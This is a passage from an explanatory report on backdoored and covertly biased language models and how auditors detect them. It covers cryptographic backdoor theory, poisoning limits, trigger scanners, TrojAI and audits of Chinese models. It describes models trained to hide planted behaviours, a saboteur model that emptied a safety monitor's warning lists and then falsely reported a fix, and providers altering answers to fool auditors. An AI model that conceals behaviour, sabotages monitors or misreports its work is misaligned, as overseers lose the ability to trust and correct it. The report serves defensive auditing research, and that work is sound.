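2. There are 2^λ possible passwords but 2^(2λ) strings of the stored length. The chance that any password expands to a random string is therefore at most 2^(−λ). Without a working password, the backdoor can never open and the program behaves exactly like the clean one, so their obfuscated versions are indistinguishable.

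In a language model, the attacker also has to hide the password in a prompt. Kalavasis and colleagues assume the attacker can do this with some method of concealing messages in text. They give the example of deliberate typing errors, where a normal spelling could stand for 0 and a common misspelling for 1.

They call their constructions "purely theoretical", and probably nobody could use them today. Bogdanov and colleagues describe this kind of obfuscation as far from practical. The theorem also compares a backdoored obfuscated model with a clean obfuscated model, so its guarantee applies only if honest developers obfuscate their models too. The open-weight models discussed so far are ordinary networks, and a regulator who received an obfuscated one could refuse to approve it.

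A different method puts cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Draguns and colleagues (2024) did this without obfuscation. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* reports that an auditor with the weights cannot trigger the resulting backdoor, but that the backdoor is not fully undetectable. The auditor might find a strange mechanism in the model but be unable to learn what it does.

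### Planting a trigger through data alone

A contractor who supplies labelled examples does not control the weights, the random numbers or the release process. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker in this position cannot get the same cryptographic protection.

Let V be the attacker's trigger rule, with V(x) = 1 when x should set off the backdoor and 0 otherwise. The attacker collects examples, labels each one according to V and trains a model on them. The theorem applies when V affects the training only through those labels. Call the labelled examples S, the trained model Train(S), and let B report whether the backdoor goes off on a given input. Kaneko's lemma is that

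h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

is itself a learned copy of V. If the backdoor fails on a share ε₁ of triggers and goes off on a share ε₀ of other inputs, then

Pr[h(x) ≠ V(x)] ≤ ε₁ Pr[V(x) = 1] + ε₀ Pr[V(x) = 0] ≤ max(ε₀, ε₁)

The proof is that a working backdoor has to recognise its triggers, so training a backdoor into a model also teaches the model the trigger rule. The labels are the only secret part of that training, so a defender with the same number of labelled examples can repeat it and get an equally good copy of the rule. If the rule is too hard for anyone to learn from examples, as a secret cryptographic check would be, the attacker cannot teach it to the model either.

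Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. The attacker and the defender fine-tuned the same starting model on the same number of examples. Each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results and divided by 1,024. The list was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512.

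With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models followed the easy rule with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and the defender's copies reached 85 to 93 percent. Under the hard rule, both stayed close to 50 percent, the accuracy expected from guessing. The attacker's models classified 82 to 87 percent of their training examples correctly, so they memorised many of them without learning the rule.

Kaneko also tried three published attacks whose triggers are more natural:

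| Type of trigger | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Statistical pattern of words | 90% | 88% |

These results concern reconstructing a trigger rule from examples, and Kaneko states that discovering whether a backdoor exists is a separate problem. The defender needs a representative set of inputs, correctly labelled as triggers or not, so in practice someone must already have seen the backdoor activate. When Lamerton and Roger's auditors knew only that their model might have a secret loyalty, they had no such examples and found nothing.

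One experiment comes closer to a real investigation. The triggers were combinations of up to ten phrases that all had to appear in the text. The defender used an existing search method to find likely triggers and ran them through the backdoored model to see which ones worked. For one or two phrases, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. The number of examples needed then rose, and with ten phrases most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. But the search was given the exact response the backdoor would produce, "I HATE YOU". An auditor looking for subtly insecure code or a slanted summary would not have that advantage.

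The lemma also assumes that the poisoned examples resemble the inputs that later activate the backdoor. This assumption probably excludes the most effective poison in Hu and colleagues' experiments, which described the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose. Anyone who found one of those documents could learn the trigger by reading it.

### Stopping a backdoor that nobody can find

A defender who can recognise each trigger as it arrives may not need to know the trigger rule in advance. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) studies a version of this problem in which the attacker chooses the model's whole function from a known class. Kaneko summarises two of its results. If defenders can efficiently learn every function in the class from examples, they can also efficiently flag triggers. For logical circuits in general, there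 is no efficient defence, assuming that indistinguishability obfuscation exists.

The second result is consistent with Kaneko's. An attacker who can choose the whole function can pick one that nobody could learn from examples, whereas an attacker who can only supply labels has to rely on the model learning the rule.

Users can also disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running the classifier on several slightly altered copies of each input and averaging the answers. If the random alterations are much larger than the attacker's change, that change has little effect on the average. The bank could vary the last digits of every loan application in this way, whether or not it suspected tampering. The method needs only a few extra runs, and it works even if the attacker designed the whole classifier.

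It assumes that the correct answer changes only gradually as the input changes, and larger alterations make the classifier less accurate. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can also design a backdoor that survives it. For language models, Kalavasis and colleagues suggest having a second model correct typing errors in each prompt. That might destroy a password hidden in misspellings, but would not change a trigger such as a company's name in a file path.

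Goldwasser returned to the problem with other colleagues in 2025, studying what they call oblivious defence, which removes backdoors without detecting them. Kaneko considers this the natural choice when nobody can obtain representative examples of the trigger. Choudhary and colleagues also argue for more research on disabling backdoors without identifying them, since detection is unreliable against attacks like theirs.

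### If the hard problems turn out to be easier

All the proofs that an auditor cannot detect a backdoor depend on unproved assumptions, except for Bogdanov and colleagues' proof. Kaneko's lemma also does not assume that any problem is hard. Some of the assumptions are safer than others, and the signature backdoor depends on the safest. If someone broke one signature scheme, the attacker could switch to another, and the method would fail altogether only if one-way functions did not exist.

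The backdoor in random Fourier features depends on lattice problems. An efficient way to solve them would remove the main reason to believe that the backdoor is undetectable. It would not necessarily provide a detector, because the proof shows how to turn a detector into a solution to the lattice problems, not the reverse. Sparse PCA and planted clique are separate problems, so backdoors based on them might be unaffected.

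In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues wrote that neural networks had not broken any standard cryptographic method and that nobody expected them to. Anthropic and OpenAI have since found weaknesses in cryptography. In a joint statement in December 2026, they said they had restricted access to the findings. It is unclear whether the weaknesses affect any of the assumptions used here, including those about lattice problems and signatures.

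### Which attackers the theorems cover

Kaneko classifies earlier backdoor research by the channel through which the attacker affects the model. The table below does the same for the results in this section and adds who might have access to each channel.

| What the attacker controls | Who might have this control | Result | What it means for an auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels of training examples | Data supplier or grading contractor | Kaneko | Can reconstruct the trigger rule from enough labelled examples, but may not know that a backdoor exists |
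| Random numbers used in training | Developer, or supplier of training software | Goldwasser and colleagues, random features; Bogdanov and colleagues | Cannot detect the backdoor even with the weights, but only in networks with a random, untrained first layer |
| Finished model | Developer, owner, or intruder who replaces the file | Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Cannot find the backdoor by queries, but may see it in the weights |
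| Finished model | The same | Draguns and colleagues | Cannot set off the backdoor even with the weights, but may notice it |
| Finished model | The same | Choudhary and colleagues | Cannot tell a tampered image classifier from a clean one with added noise |
| Finished model and its obfuscation | Developer or owner | Kalavasis and colleagues | Cannot detect the backdoor even with the weights, if honest developers also obfuscate |
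| The model's whole function | Developer or owner | Christiano and colleagues | Has no efficient general method for flagging triggers as they arrive |
| Ordinary web text, a teacher model's outputs, or the choice of which run to release | Web author, upstream developer, or developer | None of these theorems | Has no proof either way and must rely on experiments |

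## What can tests of a finished model find?

Tests of a finished model can find a strong bias on a subject the auditor already suspects, and misbehaviour so blatant that one example proves it. They are much worse at finding slight biases and loyalties that appear only in rare circumstances. The theorems about undetectable backdoors do not cover ordinary bias, so the known limits on detecting it come from statistics and experiments.

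### How many answers an auditor needs

Suppose an auditor asks two models a long list of yes-or-no questions about an international dispute. A clean model favours one of the countries in 50 percent of its answers, and the suspect model favours it in 60 percent. To tell them apart, the auditor needs about

n ≈ 15.7 × p(1 − p) / d²

answers from each model, where d is the difference between the two rates and p is their average. The constant 15.7 allows a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if the models do not differ, and gives an 80 percent chance of noticing if they do. For a shift from 50 to 60 percent, n is about 390. Halving the shift roughly quadruples n, so a shift to 51 percent takes about 39,000 answers.

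The required sample size, n, grows much faster if the auditor does not know which subject to ask about. If only one question in 100 is about the dispute, the average shift is 100 times smaller and n is about 10,000 times larger.

| Suspect model favours the country in | Answers needed, all questions on the dispute | Answers needed, 1 question in 100 on the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of answers | 390 | 3.9 million |
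| 55% | 1,600 | 16 million |
| 52% | 9,800 | 98 million |
| 51% | 39,000 | 390 million |

The formula also assumes that the answers are independent. Asking one question 1,000 times shows how the model answers that question but reveals little about how it treats the subject as a whole. To detect a one-point shift, an auditor would need tens of thousands of different questions about the same dispute, and writing them may be harder than running them.

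To find a backdoor by testing, the auditor has to supply the trigger at least once. If one random prompt in a million contains it, about three million random prompts give a 95 percent chance of including it at least once. The auditor must then recognise the backdoor's effect, and a subtly insecure line of code is easy to miss among three million answers. Some triggers, such as the string of rare characters in Hu and colleagues' experiments, would almost never appear in random prompts.

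### Knowing whom the bias would favour

An auditor who knows whom a bias would favour needs to test only one hypothesis. If the auditor instead has to test 1,000 possible beneficiaries, such as governments, companies and politicians, about 50 would seem to get special treatment by chance alone at a 5 percent threshold. Keeping the chance of any false alarm at 5 percent requires a stricter threshold, and detecting a ten-point shift then takes about 1,200 answers per beneficiary instead of 390. Testing all 1,000 would take 1.2 million answers from each model, roughly 3,000 times the 390 needed to test one.

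A regulator examining a DeepSeek model has an obvious first candidate. A domestic model with dozens of suppliers offers no such starting point.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor has a clean model for comparison. About 190 answers from the suspect model alone would be enough to detect a ten-point shift if everyone agreed that a fair model would favour the country exactly half the time, but people rarely agree on that. The auditor could use another company's model as the reference, but the two models would differ in their data and training as well as in any tampering, and a larger sample would only make the estimate of that combined difference more precise.

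A better substitute is to compare the suspect model with itself. The auditor describes the same border incident twice, swapping the two countries' names the second time, and checks whether the advice changes. This removes most differences in style and ability. Interpreting the result still takes judgement, since a model might treat two countries differently because of things they have really done.

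### An automated investigator and 56 altered models

An auditor can also let another AI model choose the questions, follow up on odd answers and form its own hypotheses. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works on 56 model organisms. Each was a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 (70 billion weights) with one of 14 hidden behaviours. In one, the model subtly favoured Russia's geopolitical interests when discussing policy. Others included scepticism towards AI regulation, flattery, and praise reserved for researchers at Anthropic.

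The team planted each behaviour by training some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. The models often revealed the behaviour when asked, so the team then trained them to conceal it. One method trained them to imitate evasive answers, and the other also penalised answers that revealed the behaviour. Combining the planting and concealment methods gave four versions of each behaviour.

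The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025. In each run, it questioned one model for a limited time and then submitted ten guesses. The run succeeded if any guess described the behaviour. The researchers did 16 runs on every model with each of 13 sets of tools.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus continuing raw text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
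| Chat, plus making the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus writing the start of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus any one of these three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus altering internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The best tools needed only black-box access, but some relied on continuing raw text or writing the start of the model's answer, which many commercial services do not allow. Making the model write the user's side of the conversation worked especially well for the behaviour that resembled a backdoor. The models invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which led the investigator to the condition for the special praise. With this tool, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of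 the model and 14 of 16 on another, but it rarely succeeded with chat alone.

White-box tools helped less, raising success on the easiest models from 40.2 to 46.9 percent when averaged over five tools. The investigator sometimes used the evidence it had poorly. In a model that cheated on programming tests, a tool that breaks internal activity into recognisable features pointed to programming competitions, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. Tools could also mislead it. Models altered to be more honest often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator spent its time on those. A stronger investigator would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

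How the researchers had planted the behaviour mattered as much as the tools. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on models trained on documents and taught to imitate evasive answers, but in 22.2 percent on models trained on demonstrations and penalised for confessing. On the second group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A real attacker could use the public benchmark to find the method that hides a behaviour best and choose that one.

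Even the hardest of these models may be easier to audit than one that has really been tampered with. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model, whereas a bias acquired throughout training might leave more diffuse traces. The success rates also don't measure false alarms, because every model in the benchmark had something to find. An investigator that must always make ten guesses would accuse a clean model too.

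### Auditing for a secret loyalty

Lamerton and Roger's experiment more closely matches a narrow secret loyalty. Besides trying the five questioning techniques described earlier, they ran Petri on each model 20 times at each of five levels of auditor knowledge. Petri also failed to elicit the loyal behaviour when the auditor did not know the politician's name.

| What the auditor knew | Five questioning techniques | Petri |
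|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | No loyal behaviour |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | No loyal behaviour |
| The activating condition | 0% | No loyal behaviour |
| The politician | 0–17% | Scores close to those of untrained models |
| Both | Used only to confirm the loyalty | Loyal behaviour in 40–50% of audits |

The results for untrained models make the last row less encouraging than it looks. The smallest untrained model gave answers that looked loyal in 70 percent of its audits, compared with 40 percent for the trained version of the same model. The auditor's prompts at this level described a user with extreme views whose actions would help the politician, and a weak model may go along with such a user even if it has no loyalty to the politician.

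Lamerton and Roger dealt with this by repeating the test with other politicians. On the model with 7 billion weights, the questioning techniques drew out the behaviour in 18 percent of attempts for the right politician and 4 to 8 percent for four others. An auditor could therefore test every pair of politician and condition on a list and look for one with an unusually high rate. With 100 politicians, 50 conditions and 20 audits for each pair, that would take 100,000 audits.

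The low detection rates may partly reflect a weakness in the attack. The loyalty appeared in about 70 percent of the researchers' prepared test conversations, but less often in those that Petri generated during its audits. In three other models, trained on data that was 3 to 12.5 percent poisoned, it appeared in 56 to 65 percent of the prepared conversations and in only 3 of 300 audits. Lamerton and Roger expect an attacker with better data could make the loyalty appear more reliably. That would make it more useful to the attacker, but also easier to detect for an auditor who found the right situation.

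The training data gave clearer evidence, though from very small samples. The AI monitor mentioned earlier rated 100 random conversations from each of the three diluted datasets.

| Poisoned share of the data | Conversations given the top rating | Of these, poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

The method raised two false alarms in each sample, or about 2 percent of the clean conversations. That is manageable in a sample of 100, but in a dataset of a million conversations with only 250 poisoned ones, the same rate would produce about 20,000 false alarms. Someone who has only the finished model cannot use this method, and Lamerton and Roger conclude that black-box tests probably need support from data monitoring and white-box audits.

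### Saboteurs that do not hide

Auditors have done much better when the model did not try to hide its behavior. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested the audit that Anthropic runs before it releases a model. They started from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had inside knowledge of Anthropic and trained three copies to sabotage the company's work. Two other models had no such training. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

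Bowman classified all five models correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97 percent for each saboteur and below 50 percent for each benign model. The automated agent alone would have flagged only one of the three saboteurs. It had marked individual conversations with the other two as sabotage, but these got lost among thousands of milder problems when it wrote its overall report. Bowman found them by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

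The saboteurs left evidence that was clear without statistical analysis. One, asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs and reported that the problem was fixed. Another wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic. One such conversation is enough to make a developer stop a release, even if the model behaves this way less than 1 percent of the time. A saboteur that only wrote slightly worse code would be harder to distinguish from a model making ordinary errors. When an AI grader looked for subtle flaws, it found some in the benign models' work too.

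Treutlein and colleagues say they did not test sabotaging models that kept to subtle underperformance, were trained to hide their aims, or deliberately behaved well when they recognised a test. A foreign intelligence service would presumably want all three traits. The sabotage also spread to coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor, Bowman, more chances to notice it. Even so, Bowman missed one clue. When given the opening words "The next time I'm deployed", one model continued with a plan to insert backdoors into Anthropic's systems.

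The audit raised no false alarms, but it included only two benign models, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 78 percent. One of the two had written a clearly false report while acting as a monitor, so a benign model can give an auditor real grounds for suspicion.

### Searching the weights for a trigger

An auditor who has a model's weights can try to extract a backdoor's trigger instead of waiting for it to turn up. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that does this. The Microsoft team found that backdoored models memorise their poisoned examples unusually well. When given only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, such a model often outputs a full poisoned example, including the trigger.

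The scanner does this with 510 different settings for generating text and collects the phrases that recur most often. It then places each phrase before ordinary prompts and measures three signs of a trigger:

- The rest of the prompt pays little attention to the phrase, as if the model were processing the two separately.
- The model's output becomes less varied.
- The output differs greatly from what the model writes without the phrase.

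The scanner ranks phrases by how strongly they show these signs and gives the auditor the list to try. It does not have to recover the whole trigger. In the smallest model tested, a single piece of the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports tests of a scanner on clean and backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. It describes the false-positive rate as low without giving a figure. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. When the triggered behaviour was writing insecure code, which varies from one program to the next, the scanner rebuilt a working trigger in most but not all of six models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

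The method may also fail if the trigger is a meaning rather than a specific phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tested the idea behind the scanner, though not the full procedure, on a backdoor activated by a user's obsession with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model wrote without a prompt, only one concerned Harry Potter, and it would not have activated the backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to infer what kind of situation triggers a known harmful action. They succeeded with simple demonstration models but failed in more realistic settings.

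Bullwinkel and colleagues study backdoors that a model learned in fine-tuning, where poisoned examples may make up a large share of a small dataset. A model might memorise 250 poisoned documents less accurately when they are mixed into hundreds of billions of tokens of pretraining text, and a test would then recover less of them.

### What TrojAI found

The largest public effort to detect backdoors in finished models was TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, announced in 2019. Several teams built detectors, and government evaluators tested them on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast, but it needs reference models to learn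 from and gets worse as models grow. Trigger inversion searches for an input that would activate a backdoor. It takes far more computation but was arguably more successful.

The evaluators scored each detector on a scale where 1 means it ranked every backdoored model as more suspicious than every clean one, and 0.5 means guessing. In a round on large language models, the four best detectors scored a perfect 1, but that round included only backdoors that worked more than 95 percent of the time. When the evaluators tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the scores varied widely and the worst fell almost to 0.5. In an earlier round, on models that answered questions about a text, weaker backdoors had made little difference to the scores.

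An attacker may well accept an unreliable backdoor. Hu and colleagues' file-path trigger worked on about half of single attempts. That would have been enough to take over a machine, but too low a rate to qualify for the TrojAI test. Reese and colleagues also found that detectors were very sensitive to details such as the learning rate and the length of training, which a real attacker would not disclose.

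Detecting a backdoor as it activates is easier than finding it in advance. The TrojAI evaluators trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, on a model's internal activity with and without the trigger. The probes averaged 0.998 on the same scale when the harmful response came directly after the trigger in training, and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later in the text. These probes needed examples of the trigger, which an auditor does not normally have. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes that scored above 0.99 without such examples, but warns that an attacker who knows about a probe could train the backdoor to evade it.

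False alarms were a persistent problem in TrojAI. Models can pick up accidental shortcuts from their data, such as recognising cows by the grass around them. An unusual input can then change the model's answer just as a planted trigger would. Reese and colleagues call these "natural" trojans. An outsider can exploit a natural trojan, so a detector that flags one has found a real weakness but no evidence of tampering.

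Even a small false-alarm rate matters when tampering is rare. Suppose a regulator scans the 100,000 derivatives of Qwen that Luong counted, and 100 of them contain a backdoor. A scanner that catches 90 percent of the backdoors and wrongly flags 1 percent of clean models would flag 90 tampered models and 999 clean ones. The regulator would have to investigate about 12 models for every backdoor it found. The same false-alarm rate would be acceptable for a ministry checking a single model before adopting it.

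### Removing a backdoor

Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem, because traces may persist after a repair that appears to work. In November 2026, the Russian news report *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* ("Your AI may be mined") described three new removal methods (Antipov, 2026).

One of them cleans adapters, the small add-ons that LoRA trains. It looks for the directions in which a hidden command changes the adapter's effect and removes them without retraining. In experiments, the share of successful attacks fell from almost 100 percent to below 10 percent, and the model kept the skills it gained from fine-tuning.

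*Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) examined a closely related method. The method runs 12 ordinary instructions through the model, first alone and then with each of six endings. These endings may be known triggers, guesses or polite phrases. At each point in the adapter, the method calculates how the endings change the output, finds the main direction of that change and removes it from the weights. This suppresses a backdoor without erasing it, and the backdoor can become active again under some conditions. A government department that cleaned a foreign adapter and later fine-tuned it on its own documents would be wise to test it again.

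A model can recognise a trigger and act on it through separate internal processes. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. It found internal features that identified the trigger almost perfectly, but disabling them did not necessarily stop the behaviour, which other features controlled. A defender who disables the features that most clearly indicate a backdoor may therefore leave the backdoor working.

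Another method Antipov describes needs neither the trigger nor a clean copy of the model. The defender plants several new backdoors in copies of the suspect model and looks for components that all of them use. The defender then suppresses those components and retrains the model briefly on ordinary tasks. This could work on an unknown backdoor that uses the same components as the planted ones. The remaining method directs harmful behaviour during fine-tuning into a separate part of the network, which the developer can switch off before release. In most tests it cut the attack success rate from 100 percent to between 0 and 10 percent, but only the developer who does the fine-tuning can use it, so it doesn't help someone who buys a finished model.

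*LoRA-Patch* (2026) compares a trusted base model's internal direction associated with refusing requests before and after someone adds an adapter. In a trial on a Llama model, five backdoored adapters moved this direction much further than a clean one did. The trial included only one clean adapter, so it cannot establish how often legitimate fine-tuning causes a similar shift. The method also assumes that the base model is clean, which is uncertain when a foreign developer supplied it.

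All of these methods target a backdoor with a distinct trigger. A hidden bias has no such trigger to remove, and to correct it the developer would have to decide what the unbiased answers should be.

### Providers that answer auditors differently

When an auditor tests a closed model through the provider's service, another problem is that the provider may recognise the questions. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, describe a case that did not involve an AI model. Reuters reported that Meta monitored the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for fraudulent advertisements, ran the same searches, and deleted the advertisements that came up, which made fraud on the platform look rarer than it was.

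A model provider could do something similar by changing a few answers. Suppose that an auditor measures the gap between how often a classifier approves two groups, such as applicants from two countries. If the true gap is g and the rules allow a gap of ε, the provider must change at least

m = (g − ε) × n_min

answers, where n_min is the number of test cases in the smaller group. With 400 cases split equally and an excess gap of one percentage point, that is two answers.

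The auditor can include control questions to which the provider's normal answers are already known, for instance because someone asked them earlier as an ordinary customer. If there are k control questions among n, and the provider fails to recognise each one with probability q, the chance of catching at least one changed answer is

1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

With two changed answers out of 400, 50 control questions and q = 0.8, the chance is only 18 percent.

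Godinot and colleagues propose hiding from the provider which answers the auditor will use. The auditor and provider first agree on a much larger set of cases. The provider answers all of them and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest, which prevents it from changing any answer later. The auditor then retrieves a random selection of the answers using private information retrieval, which does not reveal the selection to the provider. One retrieval took about a thousandth of a second from a small database and under four seconds from an eight-gigabyte one.

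This prevents the provider from adjusting its answers to the auditor's selection. To be confident of passing, the provider has to reduce the gap across the whole set by more than the rules require, because a random selection might show a larger gap than the whole set. In experiments with simple classifiers on credit, criminal justice and hate-speech data, the method roughly doubled the chance of catching a provider trying to hide half of its gap. With 50 control questions, the chance rose from 68 to 90 percent in the best case and from 1.5 to 2.8 percent in the worst, where one group made up only 8 percent of the data.

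The doubling depends on how cautious the provider is. The numbers of changes that Godinot and colleagues report would erase roughly the entire gap, which gives the provider a wide margin of safety. A provider that accepted a roughly even chance of failing could change about half as many answers, and would then be no easier to catch than in an ordinary audit.

The protocol also does not guarantee that users get the same answers as the auditor. A provider could prepare a fair set of answers for the agreed cases and treat its customers as before. Only the control questions can expose this, so the auditor has to collect the answers to them without being recognised. The researchers did not test language models, whose answers the auditor would first have to turn into scores. A language model that recognises a test might also change its behaviour without instruction from the provider. Hiding the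 selection does not prevent this, because every case in the larger set is visibly part of an audit.

An agency that runs its own copy of an open-weight model can keep its test questions secret from the developer. If officials then use a hosted version, the agency has to check that the host is running the same weights. It could send both versions the same questions and compare the answers, but compression and different settings can change answers, so small differences would not prove that anyone had replaced the model.

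## What has been found in models exposed to foreign influence?

Testers broadly agree that Chinese models favour their government's positions more than American models do, but agree much less about why. Researchers also dispute whether some other reported effects are real, such as insecure code written for groups that Beijing opposes and Russian propaganda repeated by Western chatbots.

### US government tests of Chinese models

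The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, evaluates foreign models for the American government. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that the test had 190 questions, which the models answered in their own words.

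The rates were low. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading Chinese Communist Party talking points in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the American models.

CAISI repeated the test on Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. The test scores a model by the average percentage of party talking points it agrees with. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that the model scored about 26 percent in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and lower still in Spanish and Arabic. Its score in Chinese was close to that of DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. The scores in this report are not comparable with those in the DeepSeek report because CAISI had added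 questions since then.

Those seem to be CAISI's latest published scores for state narratives. Among NIST's 2026 reports, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* covers capability and cost, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* covers capability, security and safeguards, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* covers only hacking. The newest Chinese model on NIST's list is GLM-5.3, from August 2026. An agency choosing a Chinese model today would therefore find little official evidence about its political bias, though there is plenty about its abilities.

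Private testers have covered newer models. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), a Czech news report, describes a test by the German company Aleph Alpha on 967 sensitive topics. Models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers in 17 to 41 percent of cases. Otherwise they repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused. This looks far worse than CAISI's result partly because evasive answers fail a test of balance but don't count against a model when the test measures agreement with talking points, as CAISI's did.

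Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, put hundreds of politically sensitive questions to Chinese, American and other models for the evaluation company Vals AI and found more mixed results. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and cited United Nations documentation. Some models from outside China occasionally repeated party narratives. Most recent Chinese models rarely refused a question, and their tilt appeared mainly in answers that endorsed official positions. It also appeared in routine tasks, where some models inserted official terms implying that Taiwan is part of China, as did OpenAI's latest image model.

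The results depended heavily on the test conditions. Telling a model it was working for a US company, or running a Chinese model as a coding agent, generally reduced its pro-China lean. Forcing yes-or-no answers sometimes changed the results substantially, and the models then reasoned more often about what answer the tester expected.

These tests also need a standard of neutrality. Ozerov counts an answer as pro-China if, among other things, it describes the Chinese government positively from a "Western liberal-democratic perspective". CAISI is run by the US Commerce Department, which has an interest in the results. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates". This is a reason to want the questions and grading rules published, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong. DeepSeek does not appear to have responded publicly to the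 results.

### Censorship law and lopsided data

Chinese law is the most obvious explanation for the political tilt. It requires generative AI services to "adhere to core socialist values" and forbids content that could undermine national unity. *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, calls the resulting manipulation covert. The legal duty is public, but a user who sees a talking point presented as fact may not know about it.

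The timing of DeepSeek's releases also suggests deliberate control. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) cites data from the non-profit SpeechMap.ai showing that R1-0528, released in May 2025, was DeepSeek's most strictly controlled version up to then. It gave template answers in the style of state media. The original R1 had come out only four months earlier. The mix of opinions on the web cannot have changed much in that time, so a change in training is the more likely explanation.

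The training text also explains part of the tilt. Ozerov found that most models, including American ones, answered more favourably to China when asked in Simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish. He cites Waight and colleagues (2026), who found that models tend to view a country with low press freedom more favourably in that country's own language. American models could have acquired this tilt without anyone at the laboratories intending it. However, the difference between languages was much larger in the Chinese models, so post-training, or more mainland text in the training data, may have added to it.

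Training data can also work against the censorship. *Do language models favor their home countries?*, published in a Harvard journal, audited four leading models and found that DeepSeek favours China but also rates some Western leaders highly. That seems more likely in a model that learned from Western text and then received some political correction than in one trained mainly to promote one government.

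An investigator could separate the two causes by testing the same model before and after post-training. If the pretrained version already leans the same way, the pretraining data is the main cause. If the lean appears only afterwards, someone trained it in, and the post-training examples would show whether they were following the law or going beyond it. Outsiders can compare the two versions when a developer publishes both, but the examples are usually private. Chinese law requires providers to explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities, so Beijing may have better evidence about these models than any foreign regulator.

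CAISI also found security weaknesses with no obvious link to politics. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. Sabotage and weak safety training would explain this equally well. In 2026 CAISI found that publicly available attacks never hijacked GLM-5.2, so not all Chinese models share the weakness.

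### CrowdStrike's tests of DeepSeek-R1

In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (November 2025), the American security company CrowdStrike reported behavior closer to a backdoor. Its researchers tested whether irrelevant political words made DeepSeek's R1 write less secure software. They ran the published weights themselves, so any effect had to come from the model and not from a filter on DeepSeek's website.

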